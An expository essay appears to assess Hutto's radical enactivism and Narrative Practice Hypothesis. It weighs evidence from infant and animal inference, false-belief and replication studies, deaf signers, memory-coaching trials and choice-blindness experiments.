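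*Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* makes it less likely that the process is so limited. In three experiments, infants identified a hidden object by elimination, then judged whether a person's action fitted what they already knew of that person's preferences. In a fourth, they used the conclusion to learn a new preference. The paper takes this as evidence that infants can use the results of elimination in other kinds of reasoning. An object-tracking system could pass its results to a system for understanding people, so the simpler explanation is still possible, but it must now also account for how infants use those results to reason about people.

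If infants reason "this or that, not that, so this", the finding counts against both of Hutto's positions. Negation and alternatives are among the features that distinguish propositions from maps, so even his 1998 view, that basic representation is not propositional, would be wrong about one-year-olds. If infants only track objects, the finding doesn't challenge that weaker view. It still challenges the stronger claim that basic minds have no content at all, because an infant who expects a doll in the cup when it holds a vase seems to be wrong about what is in the cup. Radical enactivists would again have to call her expectation a readiness that can go unmet but can't be inaccurate.

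A one-year-old has heard a great deal of speech and understands some words, so the experiments don't rule out every influence of language on her development. But she doesn't yet make claims and defend them, which is where content begins on REC's account. According to Scientific American, Cesana-Arlotti accepts that language matters to the developing brain, and planned to study how reasoning before speech differs from reasoning after it. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found that 36 toddlers aged between 2.3 and 3.2 years used elimination to learn new words, to learn facts about a person and to find the winner of a race. This is good evidence that children of that age use the strategy generally, but these children were already talking, so the result poses little problem for Hutto and Myin.

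### Animals that draw conclusions

Studies of animals that have never learned a language can set aside both ways in which thinking might depend on one. Nicola Clayton and her colleagues let scrub jays hide crickets on one side of a sand-filled ice-cube tray and peanuts on the other. The birds prefer crickets, which were still fresh after one day but had decayed after four. On the first two trials with a four-day wait, most of the jays looked for crickets first. By the third trial, all of them went to the peanuts first, while most still chose the crickets after one day.

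The tray gave no visible sign of which food was still good, so the jays had to rely on what they had hidden, where and how long ago. Defenders of content argue that a jay must attribute all these properties to the same crickets. Hutto and Myin could answer that the birds learned to go to one side after a short wait and to the other after a long one, because each response had led to fresh food. That answer is easier to accept for a few trays than for the thousands of caches that some birds make in the wild. But even if the jays' memories can be accurate or inaccurate, nothing in the experiment requires thoughts with the structure of a sentence. The experiment therefore challenges the stronger claim that basic cognition has no content, but not the weaker claim that it has no propositional content.

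Inference by elimination would challenge both, if researchers could show it in animals. The obvious test uses two cups, one of which hides food. The experimenter shows that one cup is empty, and the animal picks the other. Many animals can do this, but they may simply be avoiding the empty cup.

Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey devised a stricter test with four cups. One reward goes into either cup A or cup B, and another into either C or D. The experimenter then shows that A is empty. The first reward must therefore be in B, while the second is equally likely to be in C or D. An animal that only avoids the empty cup will choose B a third of the time, because three cups remain, whereas one that has connected A with B will choose B every time, apart from occasional mistakes.

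In 2021 Stephen Ferrigno, Yiyun Huang and Jessica Cantlon used a food-choice task to separate avoiding an empty place from making the full inference. They concluded that monkeys can make the inference and that it therefore doesn't require language. This is stronger evidence against REC than anything from aphasia, because monkeys have never taken part in practices of making claims.

The cup experiment doesn't quite establish that monkeys think in propositions. With enough practice, an animal could learn to take the cup beside the one the experimenter has just emptied, though success on the first trials would make that explanation unlikely. A monkey might also have graded expectations about each cup, so that seeing that cup A is empty raises its expectation of food in cup B from a half to certainty. It would then need to treat the two cups as holding one piece of food between them, but it could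 do so with something closer to a map than to a sentence.

The stronger claim is harder to defend. A monkey's expectation about B changes because of what it sees in A, and the expectation is right or wrong depending on where the food is. Radical enactivists can still call this expectation a readiness to reach for B. That description would be much harder to maintain if the monkey used the same conclusion in several ways, for instance to predict also that another monkey that had seen A empty would search in B. The infants seem to have done something similar when they used elimination to learn what a person liked.

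## Do stories teach children to understand reasons?

The one-year-olds who worked out what was in a cup could use the result to learn what someone liked, but children don't explain why people do things until several years later. A six-year-old can say that her brother is looking under the sofa because he wants his ball and thinks it rolled there. Philosophers use the term "folk psychology" for this everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and reasons. According to Hutto's Narrative Practice Hypothesis, children learn it when adults help them engage with stories about people who act for reasons. The hypothesis is separate from REC's denial that infants represent the world, so someone could accept either one without the other.

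### From beliefs and desires to reasons

In *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, Hutto uses "reason" in a minimal sense to mean a belief and a desire that fit together. We usually mention only one of them. If we say a man left a party because he believed the host had insulted him, we assume he minds being insulted more than he wants to stay. If we say a woman is heading for a cabin because she wants peace and quiet, we assume she believes the cabin is quiet.

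Children understand desires and beliefs separately before they understand how the two combine into a reason for acting. At about two, they know that different people want different things, and at about four they can say that someone believes something false. A child may know that a man is eating yoghurt, that he wants to be healthy and that he believes yoghurt is good for him, but she doesn't know why he is eating it until she sees how his belief connects eating yoghurt to being healthy. Hutto compares her to someone who has all the ingredients for a cake but no recipe. He cites a review by the psychologists Jeremy Carpendale and Charlie Lewis, who report that five-year-olds fail to use their new knowledge of false beliefs to draw further conclusions about people's perspectives.

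A folk psychologist also needs to apply the recipe to particular people. A suspicious man and a trusting one may form different beliefs about the same remark from a host. Hutto thinks other theories neglect this skill because they mostly describe how an idealised rational person would act.

Hutto also thinks we use folk psychology less than philosophers suppose. A passenger can pay a bus driver without considering what the driver believes, because both know their roles. We look for reasons when someone does something odd, and then it is usually best to ask that person. In *Folk psychological narratives*, Hutto (2008) gives the example of Jane, who arrives late for a meeting and explains that she thought it was in a different room.

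### One story, line by line

Hutto's main example is a summary of "Little Red Riding Hood" by the psychologist Angeline Lillard. It shows a good deal of folk psychology in five steps:

1. *A woodcutter tells Little Red Riding Hood that her grandmother is ill.* What people hear can change what they believe.
2. *She wants her grandmother to feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she takes one through the woods.* The desire gives her a goal and the belief gives her a means. If she thought treats would make her grandmother worse, the same desire would lead her to leave the basket at home. She has the desire because she is a kind child, so her character matters too.
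3. *She sees the wolf in her grandmother's bed and takes it for her grandmother.* The wolf's appearance gives her a false belief. A child who is listening knows better, and can see that Little Red Riding Hood acts on what she believes and not on what is true.
4. *She realises that it is a wolf, takes fright and runs away, because she knows that wolves hurt people.* A change of belief leads to a change of action. The summary doesn't mention that she would rather not be hurt, so the listener has to supply the desire.
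5. *The wolf wants to eat her, so it leaps out of bed and chases her.* A character with a different desire acts differently in the same room.

The recipe is clearest in the second step. Someone wants something, believes that a certain action will bring it about, and takes that action. This structure stays the same even when the details change from story to story. Hutto points out that the structure would still be visible if we replaced the words "wants" and "thinks" with arbitrary symbols. He therefore thinks that even a simple pattern-finding system could pick it up, and notes that artificial neural networks have learned more complicated grammatical patterns.

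Adults usually involve children in such stories as they tell them. They put on voices, hint at what the characters are up to and ask questions such as "Why do you think she did that?" Suppose a three-year-old answers that Little Red Riding Hood went up to the bed because the wolf was there. The child's father can ask whether Little Red Riding Hood knew it was the wolf, and the child can try again. On Hutto's account, the child is learning to give explanations herself, in conversation with someone who corrects them.

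According to the PhilPapers abstract of Hutto's 2008 book, children acquire this skill "only" through narrative practice, but in the earlier paper he calls stories the normal route and allows that there are others. He argues that knowing explicit rules for working out what others think is not enough, because autistic people who reportedly learned such rules never became fully at ease with others. This is weak support for the role of stories, since these people may differ from others in many ways besides how they learned. More recent research has cast doubt on the idea that autistic adults have a general deficit in understanding minds. The psychologist Lucie Zimmer found that autistic and non-autistic adults showed largely similar brain activity while watching a film about characters' mental states.

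### Theories and simulations

Psychologists often call the ability to attribute mental states a "theory of mind". Supporters of theory-theory take the phrase literally. They think a child explains actions by applying a network of principles, for instance that people try to get what they want in ways they believe will work. Some, such as Alison Gopnik, think children construct this theory much as scientists do. Others think it is an innate product of evolution.

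Theory-theory explains very well how we cope with new cases. A child who sees a neighbour climbing through his own kitchen window can suggest that he wants to get in and thinks the door is locked, even if she has never heard of anyone doing this. Those who think the theory is innate add that children master it early, although hardly any parents teach its principles. They compare this to Noam Chomsky's argument that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar because what they hear is not enough to learn it from.

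Hutto replies that children hear examples of people acting for reasons all the time, so nobody needs to teach them the principles. They can also apply a framework learned from stories to new cases. A framework need not be a theory. Chess players, for example, follow rules that determine what each piece can do in relation to the others without being theorists. This is a good answer to the argument from poor evidence, but it doesn't rule out an innate theory, because children could hear plenty of examples and still be born with the principles.

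Simulation theorists, such as Alvin Goldman, think that we understand other people by using our own minds as models. To predict what the neighbour will do, the child imagines being locked out, decides in her imagination to try the window, and attributes that decision to him. The main advantage of this theory is that she needs no stored principles about how beliefs and desires combine to produce actions. Her own already combine whenever she goes to the cupboard for a biscuit, and she can use the same process to predict what he will do.

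Hutto objects that this takes for granted the ability he wants to explain. A simulation theorist could accept the point and reply that every theory, including Hutto's, has to explain how children come to act on their own beliefs and desires. But acting for a reason is different from recognising that someone else has acted for one. Simulation also works badly when the other person differs from us in ways we don't know about.

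Hutto illustrates the last problem with a story about his wife, retold on OnFiction (2009), a blog on the psychology of fiction. She was going somewhere else, so she didn't turn towards the garage he had in mind. He hadn't guessed her reason, and he argues that neither theory nor simulation could have reliably supplied it. The anecdote shows that asking is often better than guessing, but not how anyone learned to understand the answer. A theory-theorist can say that Hutto needed a theory of mind for that.

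### Following a story without understanding reasons

The most obvious objection to the Narrative Practice Hypothesis is that children can't follow a story about reasons unless they already understand reasons. A child with no idea why a girl would take treats to her sick grandmother might hear only that a girl walked through a wood and a wolf jumped out of bed.

Hutto answers that children come to stories with several abilities, but without an understanding of reasons. They have a practical grasp of desire and belief, can imaginatively identify with characters, and respond to the characters' emotions. Their first picture books show only objects, feelings and actions, and the stories become more complicated as they get older. To understand reasons, children still have to learn how beliefs and desires combine, which the stories show.

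This removes the circularity, but it doesn't explain how a child gets from learning a pattern to understanding it. A child might learn that sentences with "wants" and "thinks" tend to come before sentences with "so", without seeing why the belief and the desire make the action sensible. She probably does see this, because she too has wanted biscuits and gone to where she thought they were. But if that is how she makes sense of the story, she is using her own mind as a model, as simulation theorists say. Hutto's appeal to imaginative identification brings his view closer to theirs than he suggests.

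A similar question arises about who told the first stories. Hutto adapts a myth by Wilfrid Sellars, in which a genius called Jones invents the idea of inner thoughts by modelling them on speech. In Hutto's version, people who already speak a complex language describe aloud how they planned and why they acted. Jones learns what a reason is just by listening to enough of these accounts. Hutto doesn't present this as history, but the myth shows that people could have acted for reasons, and talked about their plans, before anyone had a general understanding of what a reason is.

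Tollefsen, in a review of *Folk Psychological Narratives*, raises the more practical difficulty that the books she found when she looked through her children's collection rarely state anyone's reasons. The Curious George books, for example, describe what a monkey does and leave readers to work out why. If the reasons aren't in the text, a child can't find the pattern there. Presumably an adult supplies it by asking why George climbed the tree and correcting the answer, but then the child learns from the adult, not the story.

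Lillard, a psychologist, summarized "Little Red Riding Hood" to illustrate folk psychology. The summary is a little misleading because it spells out thoughts that a picture book might convey with a drawing of a wolf in a nightcap. Hutto can reply that he always meant the whole practice of telling and discussing stories, including what adults add. He also counts gossip and casual remarks about why people did things. This reply answers Tollefsen, but it makes Hutto's hypothesis hard to distinguish from the much less controversial claim that children learn about reasons by talking with people.

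### What false-belief tasks measure

Most of the relevant experiments are about false beliefs. The standard task resembles the one with the puppet and the biscuits, but children predict where a character will look for an object that someone has moved. *Actions do not speak louder than words* reports that children correctly choose the original place from around age four. Decades of research have confirmed this result.

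Hutto warns that passing the task shows an understanding of belief, which isn't the same as an understanding of reasons. He is right about versions that ask where the character *thinks* the object is. But a child who predicts where the character will *look* seems to go further. She assumes that the character wants the object, and combines this desire with the character's belief about where it is. That combination is a simple reason in Hutto's own sense. He could reply that she relies on a rule of thumb, such as "people look for things where they left them", and that she might not be able to explain why the character looks there. This is possible, but then the standard task measures something related to an understanding of reasons but not the same as it.

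### Do infants understand false beliefs?

If infants also made such predictions, stories could hardly be the source of the ability. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, reported evidence that they do. Fifty-six babies each watched an actor with a toy slice of watermelon and two boxes, one green and one yellow. According to the University of Illinois' *Bright Babies* (2005), the babies knew that the toy had moved from the green box to the yellow box. They looked longer when the actor searched the yellow box if she had been away during the move, as though this surprised them, but longer when she searched the green box if she had seen the toy move.

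On the most generous interpretation, the babies combined the actor's desire for the toy with her belief about where it was. Leslie (2005), in *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies*, wrote that the finding, if correct, gave dramatic new support to the idea that concepts like desire and belief come from a specialised brain mechanism that matures in the second year of life. On this view, younger children fail the standard task because choosing an answer makes other demands on them.

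Later studies extended the finding. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports three experiments with 118 toddlers of about 15 months, who watched characters open boxes for someone who wanted a toy. When the toys had changed places without the characters' knowledge, the toddlers preferred the character who opened the box where the wanted toy had been. They seemed to give her credit for what she was trying to do. If so, they kept track of one character's desire, another's false belief and the intention that resulted.

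*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reviews several simpler explanations of the earlier looking results. An infant might follow the rule that people go where they last saw something, or might follow what another person has registered without contrasting it with the infant's own view of the facts. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, tested whether infants treat a belief as belonging to a particular person. They replaced the original actor with someone new, who had no way of knowing about the toy. The 16-month-olds still expected her to search according to the first actor's belief, so what they were tracking differed from what an adult means by someone's belief.

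### The replication record

Many of the infant findings have also been hard to repeat. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that two-year-olds look in advance towards where someone with a false belief is about to search. Southgate and Csibra later took part in an attempt to repeat this with 160 toddlers, using the original films. In that attempt, reported in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021), only about half the toddlers looked to the right place even when they didn't need to consider anyone's beliefs. The films didn't reliably lead toddlers to anticipate actions at all, so they couldn't show whether toddlers understand false beliefs.

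Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, had already failed twice to repeat the same result, with 48 children and then with 78. Kulke and Rakoczy (2017), in *Implicit Theory of Mind*, collected attempts to replicate this and other tests that don't rely on children's answers. According to Zimmer, failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes among the 65 published and unpublished studies they examined.

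ManyBabies 2, a large collaboration that includes researchers on both sides of the debate, started with a simpler question. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people distinguish someone who knows something from someone who doesn't. They showed 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults an animation in which a mouse runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, hides in a box at one exit and then moves to a box at the other. In one version, a bear watches all this. In the other, the bear leaves after the mouse enters the tunnel and returns only when the mouse is in the second box. In both versions, the bear then enters the tunnel and is out of sight for four seconds. Eye-tracking and video recorded which exit each viewer watched during that time.

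Viewers who take the bear's knowledge into account should watch the mouse's exit if the bear saw where the mouse went, and show no preference if it didn't. The adults roughly followed this pattern. Estimates in Zimmer's dissertation, which contains the full report, imply that of the time adults spent looking at the two exits, about 58 per cent went to the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38 per cent when it didn't. The toddlers instead looked at the mouse's exit more when the bear didn't know (about 66 per cent) than when it did (about 56 per cent). A statistical model that allowed for a difference between the toddlers' two conditions fitted the data about 21 times better than one that did not, so this odd result is unlikely to be noise.

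The experiment used a carefully designed method that worked with adults, but in toddlers it failed to reveal even an ability simpler than understanding false beliefs. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked this ability or the task failed to detect it. The experiment did not test false beliefs, so it can't show that toddlers fail to understand them. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, discuss this project alongside others with null or reversed results, and conclude that testing more babies doesn't solve the problem of interpreting where they look.

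Zimmer also cites a 2016 study by Christopher Krupenye and colleagues as evidence that apes look in advance to where someone falsely believes an object is. If apes understand false beliefs, that understanding doesn't depend on stories or language. But a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something" might explain where both apes and infants look. The failures to replicate with toddlers don't refute the ape study, which used different animals and films, but they are a reason to be careful with its method.

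The infant and ape findings are still too uncertain to refute Hutto. They would fit a two-step account that Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose. On their account, toddlers first respond appropriately to a misinformed person while dealing with her directly. Only at preschool age can they step back, compare her perspective with the facts and judge that she is wrong. Hutto could easily accept this, because he thinks children get on well with people long before they attribute reasons to them.

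### Language without stories

Studies of deaf people provide better evidence that language matters. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language after they came together at new schools from the late 1970s, and later pupils made it richer. For *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed adult and adolescent signers for two years. Some had learned an early form of the language with few signs for mental states, while others had learned a later form with signs for "know" and "think". The false-belief task used pictures and very little language. As Scientific American describes it, two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves the toy.

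Adults who used the early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language were bad at understanding false beliefs, although they had dealt with other people all their lives. National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* reports that as the signs for mental states became more sophisticated, so did the signers' understanding of false beliefs. This is good evidence that ordinary social life isn't enough for that understanding. It doesn't show that stories made the difference, because a richer language lets people argue, apologise and explain what someone meant, as well as tell better stories.

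Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, studied deaf adults who had at least 25 years of life experience but had never learned a conventional language and communicated with gestures of their own. They could work out what someone else could see, but they had only a limited understanding of false beliefs. This suggests that people need language for some kinds of social understanding and not others, but it doesn't show which uses of language matter.

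Deaf children with hearing parents provide similar evidence. Many don't share a fluent language with their families in their early years, and they tend to pass false-belief tasks later than hearing children. Deaf children whose parents sign fluently generally don't have this delay, so deafness itself is not the cause. But children in signing families get more vocabulary, grammar, conversation and stories all at once.

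Training studies can separate some of these. In 2003 Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello gave three-year-olds three training sessions, some of which used objects that looked like one thing but were really another. One group talked with an experimenter about what each object looked like and what it was. Another practised sentences with that-clauses, such as reports of what someone thinks or says, without any misleading objects. Both groups improved on false-belief tasks, and children who had both kinds of training improved most. Children who saw the objects with almost no language did not improve.

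This experiment is stronger evidence than the studies of deafness, because the experimenters controlled what each group heard. It supports Hutto's broader view that language and conversation help children to understand beliefs. But the children improved without hearing stories, which counts slightly against stories as an explanation of how children come to understand beliefs. The Narrative Practice Hypothesis is about the next step, understanding how beliefs and desires combine, which the experiment did not measure.

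### Testing stories in particular

The most useful experiments would change the stories children hear. Joan Peskin and Janet Astington (2004) came close. In their study, adults read young children one of two versions of the same picture books over several weeks. One version was full of words such as "think" and "know". The other left these words out, so the children had to work out what the characters had in mind from the pictures and plot. Children who heard the first version used more of these words themselves, but those who heard the second became better at explaining actions based on false beliefs.

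The result partly answers Tollefsen's complaint about Curious George, because children may learn more when a book leaves them to supply the reasons. It fits less well with Hutto's suggestion that children pick up a pattern already visible in the words. Both groups heard stories, so the experiment can't show whether stories teach anything that other conversation doesn't.

To test whether stories teach children to understand reasons, researchers could give two groups of children the same amount of talk, with the same words for mental states and the same kinds of questions. One group would hear connected stories in which characters act on their beliefs and desires. The other would discuss separate facts about what various people want and think. Afterwards, both groups would explain new actions, including some that depend on a person's character or past. If the story group did better at this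 but no better on false-belief tasks, that would be strong evidence for Hutto's claim that stories teach exactly these skills.

Differences between families might also help test this idea. Tollefsen doubts that most children have attentive adults who regularly read to them and discuss characters' motives, and Hutto admits that he has no precise figures. If children normally learn to understand reasons through stories, those who hear few stories should have trouble explaining actions, even if they pass false-belief tasks. This is hard to check because Hutto defines stories so broadly. A child without books may still hear one when her grandmother explains why the neighbours have stopped speaking to each other.

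Tollefsen suspects that Hutto has partly changed the subject. Hutto defines folk psychology as the ability to give rich explanations of particular people's actions. Someone who believes in an innate theory of mind could agree that we learn this ability from others and still maintain that we are born with the concepts of belief and desire. Hutto would deny that we are born with these concepts, but he would need other arguments to show it. His hypothesis is most plausible as an account of how children who already have these concepts become good at using them.

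## How do language and storytelling give people access to themselves?

Someone who can explain her brother's behaviour by his reasons can usually explain her own too. She can also find out and say what she thinks, wants and has lived through. These abilities give her access to herself in the ordinary sense. Radical enactivists have particular difficulty explaining this access, because they hold that many of the attitudes that guide people have no content to report.

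### What a creature can do without words

Suppose Marta leaves a party early. On the way home she says what she now thinks (the last bus has gone), explains why she acted (the room was too hot), and recalls part of her past as her own (she once hid in the garden at her tenth birthday party). Animals and infants can't say any of these things, but they can do something related to each.

An animal may be able to act on how sure it is. In 2001 Robert Hampton reported an experiment in which two rhesus monkeys could often choose between taking a memory test and declining it for a less attractive reward. They did better on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. Something in the monkeys evidently tracked how well they would remember, but it could have been a feeling of uncertainty rather than a thought about their own memories.

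Animals also change what they do when things go badly. A dog that has burnt its nose on a stove avoids the stove. The dog doesn't have to explain its caution to itself, and it can't offer a reason, weigh one reason against another or accept a correction.

It is less clear how much of the past a creature without language can recall. Scrub jays keep track of food they have hidden, and infants can copy an action they saw days earlier. In a 1988 study by Andrew Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and touch a panel with his head to light it up. Many of them did the same a week later. Newcombe (2014) accepts that infants clearly form explicit memories, but warns that these may be general knowledge rather than memories of a particular event. An infant may know that the panel lights up when a head touches it without recalling that she watched the adult do it.

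### Knowing how and recalling when

Psychologists distinguish procedural memory, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, from semantic memory, such as knowing that Wellington is the capital of New Zealand. Episodic memory is remembering an event one has lived through, such as a first visit to Wellington.

REC starts from skills, and in *The Roots of Remembering* Hutto and Peeters describe basic remembering as "reenacted know-how". Practice has changed a cyclist's brain so that the handlebars prompt the right movements, and she doesn't need to represent any past ride. Hutto and Peeters think a similar account can cover some impressive feats of verbal memory. A leading actor in Shakespeare's time might have had to keep about 71 roles ready. Evelyn Tribble attributed this feat to rehearsal techniques, the rhythm of the verse, brief written cues, the layout of the playhouse and prompts from other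 players. She also described the actors as off-loading information onto their surroundings. Hutto and Peeters reply that practice and prompting are enough to explain the performances.

Radical enactivists treat reliving an event as a kind of imagining, in which a person partly re-enacts an earlier experience. When Marta remembers being in the garden, she may feel the damp grass again. They think this feeling need not have any content, and that content comes in when she makes a claim about the past, such as that it had rained that day. To make such claims, she needs practices learned from other people. *The is and oughts of remembering* also defends REC by pointing to the practices people need for telling the truth about their past, and notes that we can reproach someone for not remembering.

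REC therefore allows that what adults say about their past can be true or false. Michaelian and Sant'Anna explain in *Memory without content?* that REC's distinctive claim is that remembering never involves retrieving *stored* content. An experience leaves a memory trace, but the trace is only a disposition of certain brain regions to become active again in roughly the same pattern.

A disposition to produce a certain content need not carry that content, although Michaelian and Sant'Anna mention the natural objection that it seems to. A bell is disposed to sound a particular note when struck, but a silent bell contains no note. However, Marta's trace has to do more than the bell does. If she correctly says that the garden gate was green, the trace must have preserved some difference that the gate's colour made to her. A defender of content will call this accuracy, and Hutto and Peeters will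 call it covariation, so the dispute over the rat's map arises again.

Hutto and Peeters also cite evidence that people misdate events, remember more of a scene than they saw, and sometimes remember things that never happened. This evidence shows that memory isn't a faithful recording, but it doesn't support the claim that basic memories lack content. Calling a memory distorted implies that it is inaccurate, but according to REC, only the claims people make on the basis of remembering can be inaccurate. Memory can also be unreliable and still fairly accurate. Fivush and Grysman (2026) argue that accuracy and reconstruction are complementary in autobiographical memory.

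### Learning to reminisce

The psychologists Katherine Nelson and Robyn Fivush proposed in 2004 that autobiographical memory emerges gradually during the preschool years. They attributed its emergence to basic memory abilities, language and narrative, conversations with adults about the past, and an understanding of time, oneself and others.

These could work together in a conversation about a trip to an aquarium. A two-year-old may say only "fish". Her father agrees, adds that a big one splashed her, and asks what happened next. He is showing her which parts of the day are worth telling and in what order. When he asks whether she was frightened, he connects the event to how she felt. If he remembers her laughing and she remembers crying, she could also learn that her memory is her own and can differ from someone else's memory of the same event.

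Adults' earliest memories usually date from about age three or four, and psychologists call the absence of earlier ones childhood amnesia. Fivush (2004) cites research which found that the early events people remembered did not outnumber those they merely knew had happened until about age four and a half. According to *Language and autobiographical memory development from 5 to 12 years*, children begin to link events into a causal story of their lives only at about twelve.

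In *Memory and narrativity*, Hutto (2017) used this research to argue that autobiographical memory depends on mastering narrative practices. He later distinguished two versions of this claim in *Re-Imagining Episodic Remembering Without Episodic Memory*. The weak version is that narrative practice improves children's memory for particular events in their own past. The strong version is that children can't remember such events at all until they have mastered the relevant practices. Hutto takes the strong version very seriously, and suggests that most creatures may get by with a general sense of how things have gone, as someone might picture her old school without recalling any particular day there.

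The strong version is hard to combine with the standard view that a brain system produces representations of past events whether or not a child can tell stories. Hutto prefers the strong version mainly because the standard view faces the Hard Problem of Content. Someone who thinks Neander or Shea has solved that problem can accept all of Nelson and Fivush's findings and still hold the weak version.

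### Can children put an early memory into later words?

If young children store descriptions of what happens to them, they might be able to put these into words once they have learned the vocabulary. Simcock and Hayne (2002), in *Breaking the Barrier?*, tested this with 80 children aged about 27, 33 or 39 months. Experimenters visited each child at home and showed them how to work a "Magic Shrinking Machine". The child pulled a lever to turn on some lights, put a toy inside, turned a handle that made odd noises, and took out an identical but smaller toy. The children used the machine again the next day. Parents marked which of 23 relevant words, such as "ball" and "turn", their child could say.

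The experimenters returned after six months or a year and asked each child to describe the game before they brought the machine inside. They then asked her to pick out photographs of the original objects from sets of four and, finally, to work the machine. On average, the children reported 21 per cent of the 23 items in words, recognised 54 per cent of the ten photographs and repeated 64 per cent of the five actions. They had learned most of the relevant words by then, but no child described the event with a word she had been unable to say when it happened. Yet between them they picked out 36 photographs and performed 20 actions for which they had originally lacked the words.

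The absence of new words is striking, but the contrast with the nonverbal tests is less secure. A child who guessed would pick the right photograph a quarter of the time, and she might turn a handle even if she had forgotten the machine. The children also said so little that they had few chances to use a new word. They may have been least likely to use words they had only just learned, whatever they were talking about.

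But Lukowski, Phung and Milojevich (2015) cite several studies as showing that children can later talk about memories they formed without words. Simcock and Hayne had objected that in some of this work the original objects were present during the test, so the children might have been describing what was in front of them. *Fragile But Real* (Morris and Baker-Ward, 2007) reports a more specific test, in which two-year-olds who didn't know any colour words were taught to operate a bubble machine where colour mattered. Some of the children who later learned the relevant colour word could use it to describe what they remembered. So children can sometimes put such memories into words, although few seem to do so easily.

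Children can also describe very early events years later. Fiona Jack, Gabrielle Simcock and Harlene Hayne (2012) interviewed 46 children six years after they had played with the shrinking machine. About a fifth recalled it, including two who had been under three at the time.

Hutto could say that the children in the 2002 experiment had nothing to translate, because their early memories had no content. Simcock and Hayne instead concluded that the children relied on nonverbal representations. Both explanations fit the results equally well. Someone may be unable to describe a tune she remembers, whether or not her memory has content. Morris and Baker-Ward's results are no easier to interpret. A child who remembers which colour to choose might represent the colour, or she might feel drawn to it and then name it.

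### Coaching mothers

Mothers who reminisce in more detail tend to have children who remember more. *Origins of Autobiographical Memory* reports a study of 58 mothers and their children from 19 to 32 months. Both the mothers' style of talking about the past and the children's ability to recognise themselves predicted how much the children contributed to shared memories. But a talkative child may also draw more detail out of her mother, so studies like this can't show which causes which.

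Elaine Reese and Rhiannon Newcombe tested this in an experiment they reported in 2007. ANZCTR's *Growing Memories* (2019), the study's entry in a clinical trials registry, describes its design. The researchers recruited 115 mothers of 19-month-olds in New Zealand in 1999 and randomly assigned them to training or a control group. They visited the trained mothers when their children were 21, 25 and 29 months old and coached them for about 15 minutes each time. Mothers were advised to talk about one-off events, ask open-ended questions, praise the child's answers, follow her interests and rephrase a question with new information if she didn't respond. Mothers in the control group had the same number of visits but no coaching in how to reminisce.

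The trained mothers reminisced in more detail, and they still did so when their children were three and a half and eleven. According to MedPath's *Growing Memories*, their children gave a researcher more detailed memories at three and a half, especially the children who had more self-awareness when the study began. The researcher used neutral prompts such as "Anything else?", so the mothers could not supply the details.

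At eleven, children whose mothers had been coached told more coherent stories about low points in their lives, but not about high points. Mitchell and Reese (2022), in *Growing Memories*, followed up 93 of the original 115 children at fifteen. *Sharing memories sets children on path to better well-being* (Royal Society Te Apārangi, 2022) reports that those whose mothers had been coached told more coherent stories about turning points and had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. Among 94 participants at 21, those whose mothers had been coached explained the causes of turning points more clearly, had higher self-esteem and reported fewer symptoms of depression.

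These results are remarkable for less than an hour of standard coaching. Random assignment makes the early effects on memory fairly convincing. The later effects call for more caution because the researchers measured many outcomes over two decades and registered the trial only in 2019. The experiment supports the weak version of Hutto's claim but can't test the strong version, because the control mothers also talked to their children about the past and the main measure was what children *said* they remembered.

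### Reasons people invent

A person who has learned to tell good stories about herself can still get them wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

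Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by applying shared ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. In several studies, observers who had only heard about a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) interpreted the stockings study differently. If shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and kept the latest when they saw no difference, their choice was affected by the order of comparison rather than by position itself. Their denials that position had influenced them would then not be simply wrong, though they still failed to identify what had.

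Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a more direct way to catch people inventing reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but three times with each participant he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed at once in only about 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent even when suspicions they reported later were counted. In the rest, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said afterwards that they would have noticed such a swap.

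Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness, and they and others have since found it in many settings. In a supermarket experiment (2010), 180 customers detected fewer than a third of the swaps between jams or teas they had just compared. In a survey of moral opinions (2012), the researchers secretly reversed two of each person's answers, and 69 per cent of the 160 participants accepted at least one reversal. Many then argued for the opposite of their original answer.

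People can detect more swaps with help. Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues (2013) repeated the task with faces but, in some trials, first guided participants through a detailed recollection of how they had chosen. Participants detected about 80 per cent of swaps after such an interview, compared with about a third without one. The interview gave them longer to think about the original face, which may explain some of the improvement. But the result suggests that other people's questions can help us find our reasons as well as lead us to invent them.

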